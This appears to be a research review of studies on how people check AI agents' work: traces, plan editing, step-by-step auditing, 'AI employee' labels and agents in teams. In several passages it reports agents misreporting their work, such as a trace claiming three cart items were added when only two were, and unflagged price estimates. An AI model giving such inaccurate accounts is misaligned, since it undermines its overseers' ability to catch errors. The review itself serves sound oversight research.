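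*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations led people to accept more of the correct advice, but not to reject more of the wrong advice. The AI combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on the car's specifications, and some participants saw both. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement made the AI no more likely to be right. Seeing the two disagree did not change people's decisions.

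A trace can falsely reassure people in the same way. In the invented payment example, the account number in the supplier's record matches the invoice only because the agent copied it from the invoice.

Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This does not mean that people did worse with AI help than without it, and some teams do outperform both the person and the AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering quiz questions with AI help got 81.7% right, compared with little more than a third for people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team.

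*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely produce this kind of team. According to Mishra and colleagues, how much people rely on advice depends more on whether they can check it than on whether it comes with an explanation. A trace should meet that standard well, since it includes actions, sources and screenshots that the reader can check. But it is also much longer than an explanation of one piece of advice.

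### Three tasks with a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on traces. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser. Its trace includes a plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

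In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, save a list of every tuna appetizer on a cooking website, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or send the agent messages.

Despite this, the person and agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. These figures exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

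The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was estimating the price of a child's ticket when it could not find the actual price. This happened in six attempts. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

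In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The cart contained only two items, but the trace listed three as added, and the participant believed it.

Another participant did spot a warning sign, that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but decided: "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants said the trace was long, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. Many looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. That approach can catch an absurd total, but it can miss plausible errors, such as an estimated ticket price in place of the real one or a fraudster's account number.

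This study tested only one display, so it cannot show how many errors a better trace would have prevented. Some of the failures were also beyond the participants' control. For example, two people asked for the resident price, but the agent didn't provide it.

### Flowchart, Citation and Specification

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

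- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short paragraph giving the answer, the reasons for it and a brief account of the process. Clicking on an underlined phrase opened the evidence for it.
- **Specification:** a list of requirements that the answer had to meet, ticked if the agent had met them, and a list of assumptions the agent had made. For a museum membership, one assumption might be that the family would not bring guests.

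Twelve participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each display, and could always open the full trace. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
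|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

Specification did best, but only six judgements separated it from Flowchart on wrong answers. Each display also had its own tasks, so the errors shown with Specification may have been easier to find.

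People took longer with Specification and opened the full trace eight times, compared with four times with Flowchart and two with Citation. Some complained that the two lists gave them little idea of how the agent had reached its answer. This confusion may have helped them by sending them back to the evidence, a possibility Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest investigating.

The participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers help explain Flowchart's poor result. Six of the twelve defended at least one wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

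Comparing an agent's method with your own is a sensible way to check the method. Participants sometimes caught errors this way. One realised that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child. But an agent can choose the right steps and carry one out badly. A diagram showing "visit website, open page, read price" would look the same even if the agent had read the wrong line on the page.

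The invented payment would make a tidy flowchart of four sensible steps, and nothing in it would point to the missing phone call.

Seeing evidence on the screen could be just as persuasive. One participant accepted a wrong answer because they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. Others did not open all the screenshots, or missed something while believing they had checked thoroughly. A participant who preferred Specification said it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two displays conveyed unjustified confidence.

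On average, people ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference. But it came first when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they thought each one supported checking.

### Time, accuracy and confidence

The third study tested a more polished version of Specification, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on its evidence took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, which made the comparison fairer.

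They reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = (average with new display − average with old display) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

The standard deviation measures the spread of the results, and the correction slightly reduces g because small samples tend to exaggerate it. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whether positive or negative.

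When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. This is a medium-sized saving (g = −0.65), but it applies only to errors that people caught. Across all judgements, the new display saved about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The published averages also imply how these divide between wrong and right answers:

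| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The new display therefore did not help participants catch any more wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which people had rejected with the old display.

Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 3.64 with the old display and 4.82 with the new one (g = 0.85). When they correctly accepted a right answer, it was slightly lower with the new display (4.71, compared with 5.05). With the old display, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. With the new display, that difference disappeared, so asking people how sure they were would have been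 less useful for spotting errors.

All these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, run from −1.54 to 0.12 for the time taken to catch an error and from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy. Both intervals include zero, so the new display may have had no effect on either measure. For people's confidence when they missed an error, the interval runs from almost exactly zero to 1.88.

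The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers created them by hand from the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly wrote that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. This is a serious weakness because such accounts are often inaccurate. One participant noted that the display could not show uncertainty and seemed "100% confident".

Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life. People who have used agents at a technology company may also read a trace more easily than an accountant would.

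### Finding which agent failed

Flowcharts did better in a study where people already knew something had gone wrong. *XAgen* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns the logs from jobs shared by several agents into a flowchart, with a box for each agent, task and tool. Users can comment on any result, and a separate AI model scores each one and gives its reasons.

Eight people from the researchers' organisation tried XAgen. Four had extensive experience of developing AI systems, and the other four had some, a little or none. They had to improve two sets of agents that the researchers had deliberately designed to do poor work, such as producing a web page without its styling. Participants rated XAgen above a combination of raw logs and a commercial dashboard for developers, for both understanding and ease of use. They liked the flowchart best of its three main features.

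This is consistent with Flowchart's poor result in the other study. XAgen's users were comparing it with raw logs and looking for the source of a known problem. A map of who did what suits that task, but it is less helpful to someone who doesn't know whether there is a problem, like the finance manager on Wednesday morning.

Wang and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately people found faults, so the evidence for XAgen consists of ratings and comments. Three participants said the AI's scores helped them quickly find the agent responsible. Another found the AI's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". That is encouraging if the feedback is right, but it suggests this person might not question it if it were wrong.

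### Checking the plan first

Another approach is to let people see and correct the agent's plan before it acts. The largest experiment on this, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), recruited 248 people through an online work platform. It gave each person six everyday tasks, such as making a credit card payment or booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, and some could step in while the agent carried them out.

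Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who could not edit them, 79% to 97% trusted each one, depending on the plan and the group. One of these plans put two actions into a single step, and the agent then left out one of the transactions. Nobody who was unable to edit that plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it.

Editing also damaged plans that had nothing wrong with them. On a five-point scale, scores for the three good plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. In one task, 89% to 95% of results were correct in the groups that could not change the plan, compared with 75% to 82% in the groups that could.

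Stepping in while the agent worked helped people with one task, in which the agent often chose a travel itinerary that did not match the request. Correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, so most people still ended up with the wrong itinerary. Taking part in both planning and execution also made the work more demanding for them.

All three flawed plans were for the riskier tasks and all three good plans were for the safer ones, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of a task that sounds important. But people were evidently willing to trust a bad plan even when more was at stake.

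A newer design is meant to direct people's attention to specific parts of a plan. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) highlighted the assumptions and decisions in coding agents' plans and let developers comment on each one. Interviews with ten practitioners had suggested a need for this. Six skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

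Sixteen developers used both Waypoint and a coding agent's ordinary planning mode. After seeing the first plan, they spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising it with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes in the ordinary mode. With Waypoint, they also made more separate comments and requests (83 versus 54) and asked for tests or other evidence more often (20 times versus 6). They felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent proceed.

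It is less clear that they understood the plans better. Fifteen of the sixteen said that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question quiz were not significantly different. A quiz that short could easily have missed a modest improvement. The researchers also planted no errors in the plans, so the study cannot show whether Waypoint helps people find them.

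Waypoint seemed to make agents more likely to follow the developers' requests. When agents later carried out the plans, they followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests from Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 from ordinary plans. The requests differed between the two groups, so this is only a rough comparison. For a finance team, the result suggests that "call the supplier first" might work better as a condition the agent has to record as met than as a remark in the chat.

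### Pausing after each step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested a design in which people check an agent's work as it happens. Their agent, Pista, works in Excel and pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows what it did and why, with the formula and cells involved. The user can ask a question, correct that step or try an alternative before moving on.

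The 16 participants were more like the people in a finance team than most study participants are. Twelve were graduate students and four worked in financial analytics. Each did two 15-minute tasks, such as calculating expected revenue from several sheets, one with Pista and one with a similar agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

When asked to explain what the agent had done, people made an average of 4.38 relevant points with Pista, such as naming a formula or describing why a value had changed, and 2.94 with the other agent. Their corrections to Pista were also shorter, at about 13 words per instruction compared with 28, because they could point to a single step instead of describing the whole task again.

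The effect on errors was smaller. Sessions with Pista turned up an average of 2.12 problems, compared with 1.75 with the other agent, including problems the software flagged. The paper does not report this difference as statistically significant. The finished spreadsheets met 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% with the other agent, so people who understood more of the process did not produce noticeably better work.

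Several participants said that seeing each step helped them catch things they would have missed. But one participant trusted Pista more as a result and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Pausing requires someone to be present, which is easier to arrange for a 15-minute spreadsheet task than for a long job.

### What people know after the agent has finished

Someone may need to understand an agent's work even if it contains no errors, for example to answer an auditor's question or take over when the agent is unavailable. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of understanding with 54 computer science students, who built a small web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that offered only short, general examples, so the students had to write or adapt most of the code themselves.

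The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on a quiz about their own code, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. The quiz covered what the code contained, what parts of it were for and what would happen if someone changed them. These students had been able to review every change and read the agent's summaries.

How students reviewed the changes seemed to matter. Those who accepted them one file at a time averaged 78% on the quiz, compared with 62% for those who accepted them by sending the next request. But the groups had only seven and six students, and those who accepted file by file already knew more about web programming. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average.

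All the students then had to add features to their games without the agent. The agent group did no worse overall, because they started with better code. After adjusting for that head start, they did worse than the students who had written more of their own code.

This experiment compares reading an agent's work with doing the work. It is therefore more relevant to a team member who used to change the supplier's bank details and now approves the changes than to a manager who would never have entered them herself. After a few months, the team member may find it harder to explain how the process works, but the study covered a single session and did not measure how understanding changes over time.

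The students knew they understood less, but they still preferred the agent. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." Some saw no reason to look at the code, since they could see whether the game worked. A finance team is similarly tempted to skip checking the agent's work when it reports a payment as scheduled and nobody complains.

### Conditions that make checking easier

People are more likely to check an AI's work when checking takes little effort compared with what they expect to gain. Sabouri and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance if they made an answer easier to verify. They also cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think harder before accepting advice reduced overreliance. However, people preferred the easier systems, even though they performed worse with them.

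Explanations may therefore have failed in many experiments because they gave people more to read without making the answer easier to check. A useful display would reduce the work of checking a particular fact. The highlighted screenshots in the third Magentic-UI study did this for one participant, who had struggled to find a small detail on a crowded page with the old display.

Help with checking has also worked for some specialised tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI that helps people review requests for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond. The AI made a separate recommendation on each legal requirement. Reviewers caught most of its mistakes, and the ones they accepted lowered their accuracy less than its correct recommendations raised it.

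In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used an AI to help find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The AI's advice, when explained, was most useful as a quality-control step. The specialists usually did not beat the AI at identifying individual awakenings, but they often did better than it on the overall counts that matter for patients. One specialist relied on the AI too heavily and accepted awakenings that had not happened.

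In both cases, the person had something specific to check and a source other than the AI's account to check it against. That is different from being asked whether an agent's process looks reasonable. An approval request with a space to record the call to the supplier would give the finance manager something just as specific to check, but none of these experiments tested one.

### Checking as a group

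The experiments on agents' traces and plans all tested one person at a time, usually someone who had set the task or was pretending to have. A shared trace has several readers. One may know about the rule requiring a phone call, and another may recognise that the supplier has never changed banks. But each may also assume that somebody else has checked.

In the nearest experiment, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (*Better Together?*, 2024) gave 43 people without AI expertise explanations of an algorithm that Austria's employment service had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Twelve people studied the explanations alone, and the rest worked in eight groups of three to five. The explanations were short answers to 36 questions about topics such as the algorithm's data and intended use.

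People working alone read the explanations in more depth and did better on the study's tasks, but missed having others to talk to. The groups used the explanations to reach a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against using the algorithm. A finance team might therefore do better to decide in a meeting whether the agent should be allowed to change bank details, and to have one person with time to read check particular changes.

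That conclusion is tentative because the explanations described how a system worked rather than what an agent had done, and the groups were not looking for planted errors. The groups also discussed the explanations together in one session, whereas colleagues who open the same trace at different times, as the finance team would, cannot easily tell how carefully anyone else has read it.

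## Who feels responsible for an agent's work

A manager who can follow an agent's trace may still not check it carefully if she thinks of the work as somebody else's. How a company describes its agents could affect this. Some companies give an agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether managers review work differently when they believe it comes from such an "AI employee".

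### The same documents under three labels

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. About a week later, 857 of the respondents took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the results of the 813 who passed an attention check.

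Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The finance managers checked budgets and the human-resources managers checked job descriptions. One randomly chosen group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them. The third group read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

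Across all 813 managers, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on how well they found errors, whether they asked for further review or how much responsibility they took. A large average effect on error detection is unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 3 on a 100-point scale. Managers missed more than half of the planted errors under every label.

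The results were different for managers whose companies already listed agents on a chart. The table shows how much each outcome changed when the label was "AI employee" instead of "AI tool", with the AI-tool average in brackets.

| Outcome, in points out of 100 | All managers | Companies without agents on a chart | Companies with agents on a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detection score (F1) | −0.4 (48) | +1.5 (49) | −6.9 (44) |
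| Share of planted errors caught | −0.4 (41) | +1.5 (42) | −7.1 (37) |
| Share of managers asking for further review | +2.6 (46) | −3.1 (45) | +22.1 (50) |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −1.7 (59) | +0.5 (62) | −9.3 (51) |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3.2 (14) | +1.7 (12) | +8.4 (19) |

F1 here combines the share of planted errors a manager caught with the share of her objections that were correct. For the last two rows, managers divided 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, the AI system, the company's leaders and anyone else.

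Wiles and colleagues think the label "AI employee" matters only where people have a reason to take it seriously. In a company that has never treated software as staff, it may sound like a figure of speech. Where the agent is on the organization chart, a manager may feel that she is supervising someone else's work and that whoever did it is responsible for the mistakes. But the company can't discipline the agent as it would a person. One manager told the researchers that nobody would give the AI a low performance review, but that a mistake was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

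Calling the author a human employee did not have the same effect. In companies with agents on a chart, managers who thought they were checking Alex's work scored about 5 points higher than those checking an AI tool's work, and fewer of them asked for further review. Managers evidently did not treat ALEX-3 as they would a human subordinate.

### Is asking for another review passing the buck?

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, called the extra requests for review "passing the buck" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026) for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. The way the experiment measured those requests also supports a more charitable interpretation.

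Nearly everyone asked for a second review when they had nothing to lose by asking. The researchers had expected this, so they had also planned a version of the question that put reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had. The average manager caught only about 40% of the errors, so asking was often the right choice.

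In companies with agents on their organization chart, the AI-employee label led more managers to make the right decision about whether to get help. The share who asked for help when they had done badly, or declined it when they had done well, was about 17 percentage points higher than with the AI-tool label. However, managers with the AI-employee label found fewer errors.

A second reviewer might catch what the first one missed, but the experiment ended before any second review. Older research on automation gives some reason for doubt. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews on a simulated flight were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that an automated aid had not flagged, and to follow its wrong advice.

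### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The sample included few managers with agents on their company's chart, so the estimates for them are imprecise. If they made up 23% of the 813, there were about 190 of them, or roughly 60 for each label. The label's effect on F1 was 8.4 points worse for them than for the other managers, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from less than 1 point to about 16. The evidence on responsibility is weaker still, because the difference between the two groups of managers was significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%.

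Another problem is that dividing a sample in enough ways will eventually produce a group that seems to show an effect. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), names the main outcomes but does not mention a comparison by organisation chart, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about the newest version of the study, Heil writes that this comparison was not the main one the researchers had registered.

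The researchers' checks show that patterns can also appear in other subgroups. In companies with up to 1,000 employees, the AI-employee label moved about 6 points of responsibility away from managers, and about as much towards the AI, without affecting error detection. Their theory doesn't obviously predict this, since the smallest companies are less likely to put agents on an org chart.

Each manager saw a randomly chosen label, so the comparison of labels within these companies is fair. But whether a company put agents on its chart was not random. The companies that did tended to be larger, and their managers used AI more and were less senior. Any of these differences might explain why the label affected those managers. Wiles and colleagues found that none of daily AI use, company size or working in the technology industry reproduced the full pattern, but they did not report the same check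 for seniority.

### Why the published figures differ

Published figures for the fall in error detection range from 16% to 18%. The study measures error detection in two ways, which adds to the confusion. In the March 2026 draft, F1 fell by 6.9 points from 44, or about 16%, and the share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37, or about 19%.

Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, reports that a version dated 1 July 2026, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", keeps the 16% figure. Heil gives 17% for the newest version, with the same changes of 22, 9 and 8 points for further review and responsibility. The figure is 18% in O'Donnell (2026), *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, and in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary from BCG, the consulting firm where three of the four researchers work. None of these accounts explains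 the 17% or the 18%, though a small change to the analysis could produce either.

More importantly, some accounts don't say whom the 18% figure describes. BCG and O'Donnell present it as a result for managers in general, but the average manager in the study showed no clear effect. Krass's article for an MIT research group, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, does report that the overall differences were not significant. Rogelberg also writes that the AI-employee label made people more worried about their jobs, but the March draft found no such effect in the experiment. It found only that managers worried more when their real leaders presented AI as a teammate, which may have other causes.

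### Expecting to answer for the result

Wiles and colleagues draw on older research suggesting that people take more care when they expect others to evaluate their judgement. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, tested this idea with automation long before companies had AI agents.

In *Accountability and automation bias*, also from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to carry out simulated flying tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They looked at whether students missed problems because the aid had not pointed them out, or followed its wrong instructions despite better information on the other instruments. Students relied on the aid less blindly when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

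The finance manager could make both kinds of error with the invented payment. She might overlook the missing phone call because the agent did not mention it, or approve the new account on the agent's word even though an older statement showed a different number. The experiment suggests she would take more care if she knew she would have to account for her decision.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, found that telling the pilots they would be accountable made no measurable difference. But those who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

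How people are asked to explain their decisions probably matters too. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only when people know about it before they make up their minds, don't know which answer their audience prefers, and answer to an audience that cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. Most of these conditions hold for a manager who knows in advance that an auditor will ask how she verified each new bank account. But if her director has already made it clear that he wants the payment out by Friday, having to answer to him could push her towards approving it.

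### Explanations and blame

An agent that explains itself might also change whom people blame. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), Lima and colleagues argue that a system that gives reasons for its decisions can seem to deserve blame itself, which draws attention away from its developers. They also worry that if someone affected by a decision, such as a patient, has seen an explanation, others may wrongly assume that person had some control over the decision. This resembles the moral crumple zone, except that the person who takes the blame may not be operating the system.

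Lima and two colleagues tested part of this argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). Across three studies with 1,153 participants, whether an AI system was explainable did not affect how much people blamed the system, its designers or its users. People blamed designers and users more when they considered the system unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. Their blame of the AI depended on whether they thought blaming a machine was appropriate at all.

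These results are evidence against the idea that explanations shift blame by themselves. They do not rule out the other danger Lima and colleagues describe, that a company will deliberately use an explanation to find a scapegoat. The participants also judged harm as outsiders, whereas the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment judged work they had just reviewed. The finance manager might blame the agent for her own oversight even if an outsider reading the same trace would not.

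### What a name in the record might do

An auditor needs the record to show which actions the agent took. But if the agent is named Alex and the record reads "Alex updated the supplier's bank details", a manager may start to think of the change as Alex's responsibility. Krass quotes a manager whose company named its agent Kevin. The manager described the reaction to errors there as "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

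The experiment does not show that a name alone has this effect, because the introductions differed in other ways. Managers with the AI tool read that they had recently started using it and had used it to draft the documents themselves. The other managers read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, appeared on the department's chart and had drafted the documents, with no mention of their own involvement. A manager could reasonably expect fewer errors from a system with six months in the job. The experiment also did not test a name in an action log, where it may be one field among many.

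It may help for logs to name the people involved in an action as well as the agent. For example, an entry could read "Bank details changed by the finance agent at the request of [requester]. New account not yet verified by [manager]." This gives an auditor the necessary distinction between software and people, and shows the manager that she still has to verify the account. The wording is closer to the AI-tool introduction, in which the manager was clearly the one using the software, but nobody has tested whether such wording improves checking.

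### Naming a responsible person

Wiles and colleagues recommend making a person explicitly accountable for each agent's work. Wiles told Dunham, "Every agent is owned by a person". Linear's rule that a human keeps final responsibility follows the same idea. Wiles and colleagues did not test their recommendation, and no published experiment appears to have compared teams that name an owner for each agent with teams that don't.

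In their experiment, ALEX-3 was already the manager's direct report, and the manager had to review and sign off the drafts. Even so, where the label had an effect, managers took less responsibility for ALEX-3's work than for the AI tool's. Putting an agent under a manager on a chart is evidently not enough to make her feel responsible for its work. Telling her explicitly that she will have to answer for its errors might do more, as it did for the students in the flight simulation, but the pilots' results show that people can be told this and not change their behavior.

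The owner and the reviewer may also be different people. Suppose the company names its IT administrator as the owner of the finance agent. The manager who approves payments could then assume the administrator is watching for fraud, while the administrator assumes that managers check the payments. It would make more sense to hold the administrator responsible for the agent's permissions and the manager for verifying new bank accounts.

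Whoever is named as an agent's owner also needs the power to act. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article on the human-resources trade site People Managing People, argues that policies may name accountable leaders, but records of people overruling an AI show whether those leaders can actually make decisions. A company could count how often the owner had stopped or reversed the agent's work. A low count would be hard to interpret, though, because the agent might rarely make mistakes, or the owner might not be looking or might be afraid to object.

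Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) are running a field experiment, registered as *Creating AI Coworkers*, at a large consulting firm where employees can build AI agents trained on their own knowledge. Half of the employees will receive credit for their agents through recognition, visibility and chances of promotion. The experiment may show whether people put more into an agent when they get credit for it, but getting credit for good work is different from having to answer for errors.

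Researchers could test the remedy directly by giving managers the same agent-written documents and varying who is named as responsible: nobody, a colleague, or the manager. Some of the managers named as responsible would also learn beforehand that they must explain how they checked the work. The researchers would need to count the errors that remain after any second review, because managers might say they feel more responsible without catching more errors.

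## What happened when agents joined working teams

Most experiments on checking gave one person an agent's work and a set time to look for errors. In a working team, people divide their attention between the agent's messages and everyone else's, several people give the agent instructions, and nobody knows whether there is an error to find. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account so far of agents in working teams in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*. Their company, Google, used an agent called Team Agent in more than 20 of its teams over five months.

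Team Agent had its own account and worked in chats, documents and bug-tracking software. Like Claude Tag, it answered when someone tagged it, but it also acted on its own initiative. It scheduled meetings, filed bugs, commented on documents and reacted to messages with emojis.

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026, choosing some who liked the agent and some who didn't. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers, and the rest were research scientists, program managers and a product manager, so the study offers little evidence about other kinds of work, such as accounting or casework. Four had used the agent for only a week. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but they did not run the interviews and saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. Even so, the interviewees were talking to colleagues about their own company's product, which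 may have made some of them more polite. The findings are based on what people remembered and felt, so they don't measure how often things happened.

### A false sign that help was coming

One participant said that when Team Agent reacted to a request for help in the team chat, colleagues stopped replying because "they assume someone is handling it, but really it's the agent". The agent was not helping. The participant called this a "bystander effect", psychologists' term for people's tendency to hold back when others could step in.

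Another participant's comments suggest why this happens. Colleagues use emoji reactions to show that they have noticed or dealt with a message. When an agent adds one, people have to work out what, if anything, it means.

Suppose someone in the finance channel asks, "Has anyone called the supplier about the new account?" and the agent adds a thumbs-up. The log would accurately record the reaction, but the manager might think somebody had called and let the payment go ahead. The agent's visible activity would have made the missing call harder to notice.

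Only one participant described colleagues falling silent in this way, and nobody checked whether requests went unanswered for longer. Researchers could test this using the more than 41,000 messages that people and the agent sent during the deployment, by comparing how long people waited for a human reply with and without a reaction from the agent. In the meantime, a team could stop its agent from using emojis that people read as promises. Linear's practice of showing a human name beside every task might also help, because people could see that a request with no name still needed someone.

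### Changes that people could not trace

One participant told Team Agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant told the researchers, "I have no idea where that updated in her memory." The participant also compared the agent to an intern who takes orders from nine people.

A stored instruction can matter more than a single action, because it may affect everything the agent does afterwards. Suppose a member of the finance team once told the agent that this supplier's invoices did not need checking. The log of Tuesday's payment would show the agent reading an invoice and changing a record, but the instruction to skip the check would be in a chat message from months earlier. To find it, the manager would need a list of the agent's standing instructions, including who gave each one and when. In Claude Tag, only the organisation's most senior administrators can see the agent's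 saved notes.

Team Agent's work on documents caused a related problem. It treated old drafts and current documents as equally reliable, and flagged differences between versions as contradictions. One morning, developers found a batch of comments in which the agent said things were wrong or out of date, and they lost time working through them. Qadri and colleagues write that when the agent made a chain of mistaken edits in a shared document, people had no easy way to isolate, audit or undo its changes. The software's designers had assumed that whoever made a change could explain and reverse it.

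Giving the agent its own account was evidently not enough to solve this. A team also needs to see all the changes from one task together and be able to reverse them without losing what people have written since. Even a good undo button can't reverse every effect outside a document. Restoring the supplier's old account number the following week, for example, would not recover the 12,400 euros.

### Suggestions that anyone could accept

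Another approach is to stop agents from editing shared documents directly. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) built an editor in which agents could only add comments, and people decided whether to put the suggestions into the text. Thirty people, mostly students and university staff, used it in 14 groups for a week to work on their own writing projects or on an essay about AI.

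Everyone in a group could see and edit every agent, give it tasks and read a log of the tasks it had run. But people treated an agent's instructions as belonging to whoever had written them. Ten of the 11 updates to agents came from the agent's creator. If a finance team behaved the same way, a fault in its agent's instructions might go unfixed because colleagues did not feel entitled to change them, even though the software allowed it.

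People were much more willing to use the results of each other's agents. Suggestions became "action items" for the whole group, which anyone could accept or reject. The 13 groups with full logs accepted 152 suggestions:

- In 88 cases, the person who accepted the suggestion had started the comment thread it appeared in.
- In 48 cases, a colleague had started the thread.
- In 16 cases, an agent had added the comment while working through the whole document.

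People took about two minutes on average to accept suggestions in their own threads, and about an hour in threads that a colleague had started. A few very long waits raised the second average, and many groups were not online at the same time. Still, a suggestion that everyone can see may wait a long time for a response. Agents that worked through whole documents also left so many comments that some people felt overwhelmed and ignored them.

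Participants disagreed about whether agents should work while they were away. One set up a task that wrote a recap after everyone had logged off, and liked coming back to it. Another hated the idea of an agent "doing stuff when I was not there". Only seven of the groups' 67 tasks ran automatically.

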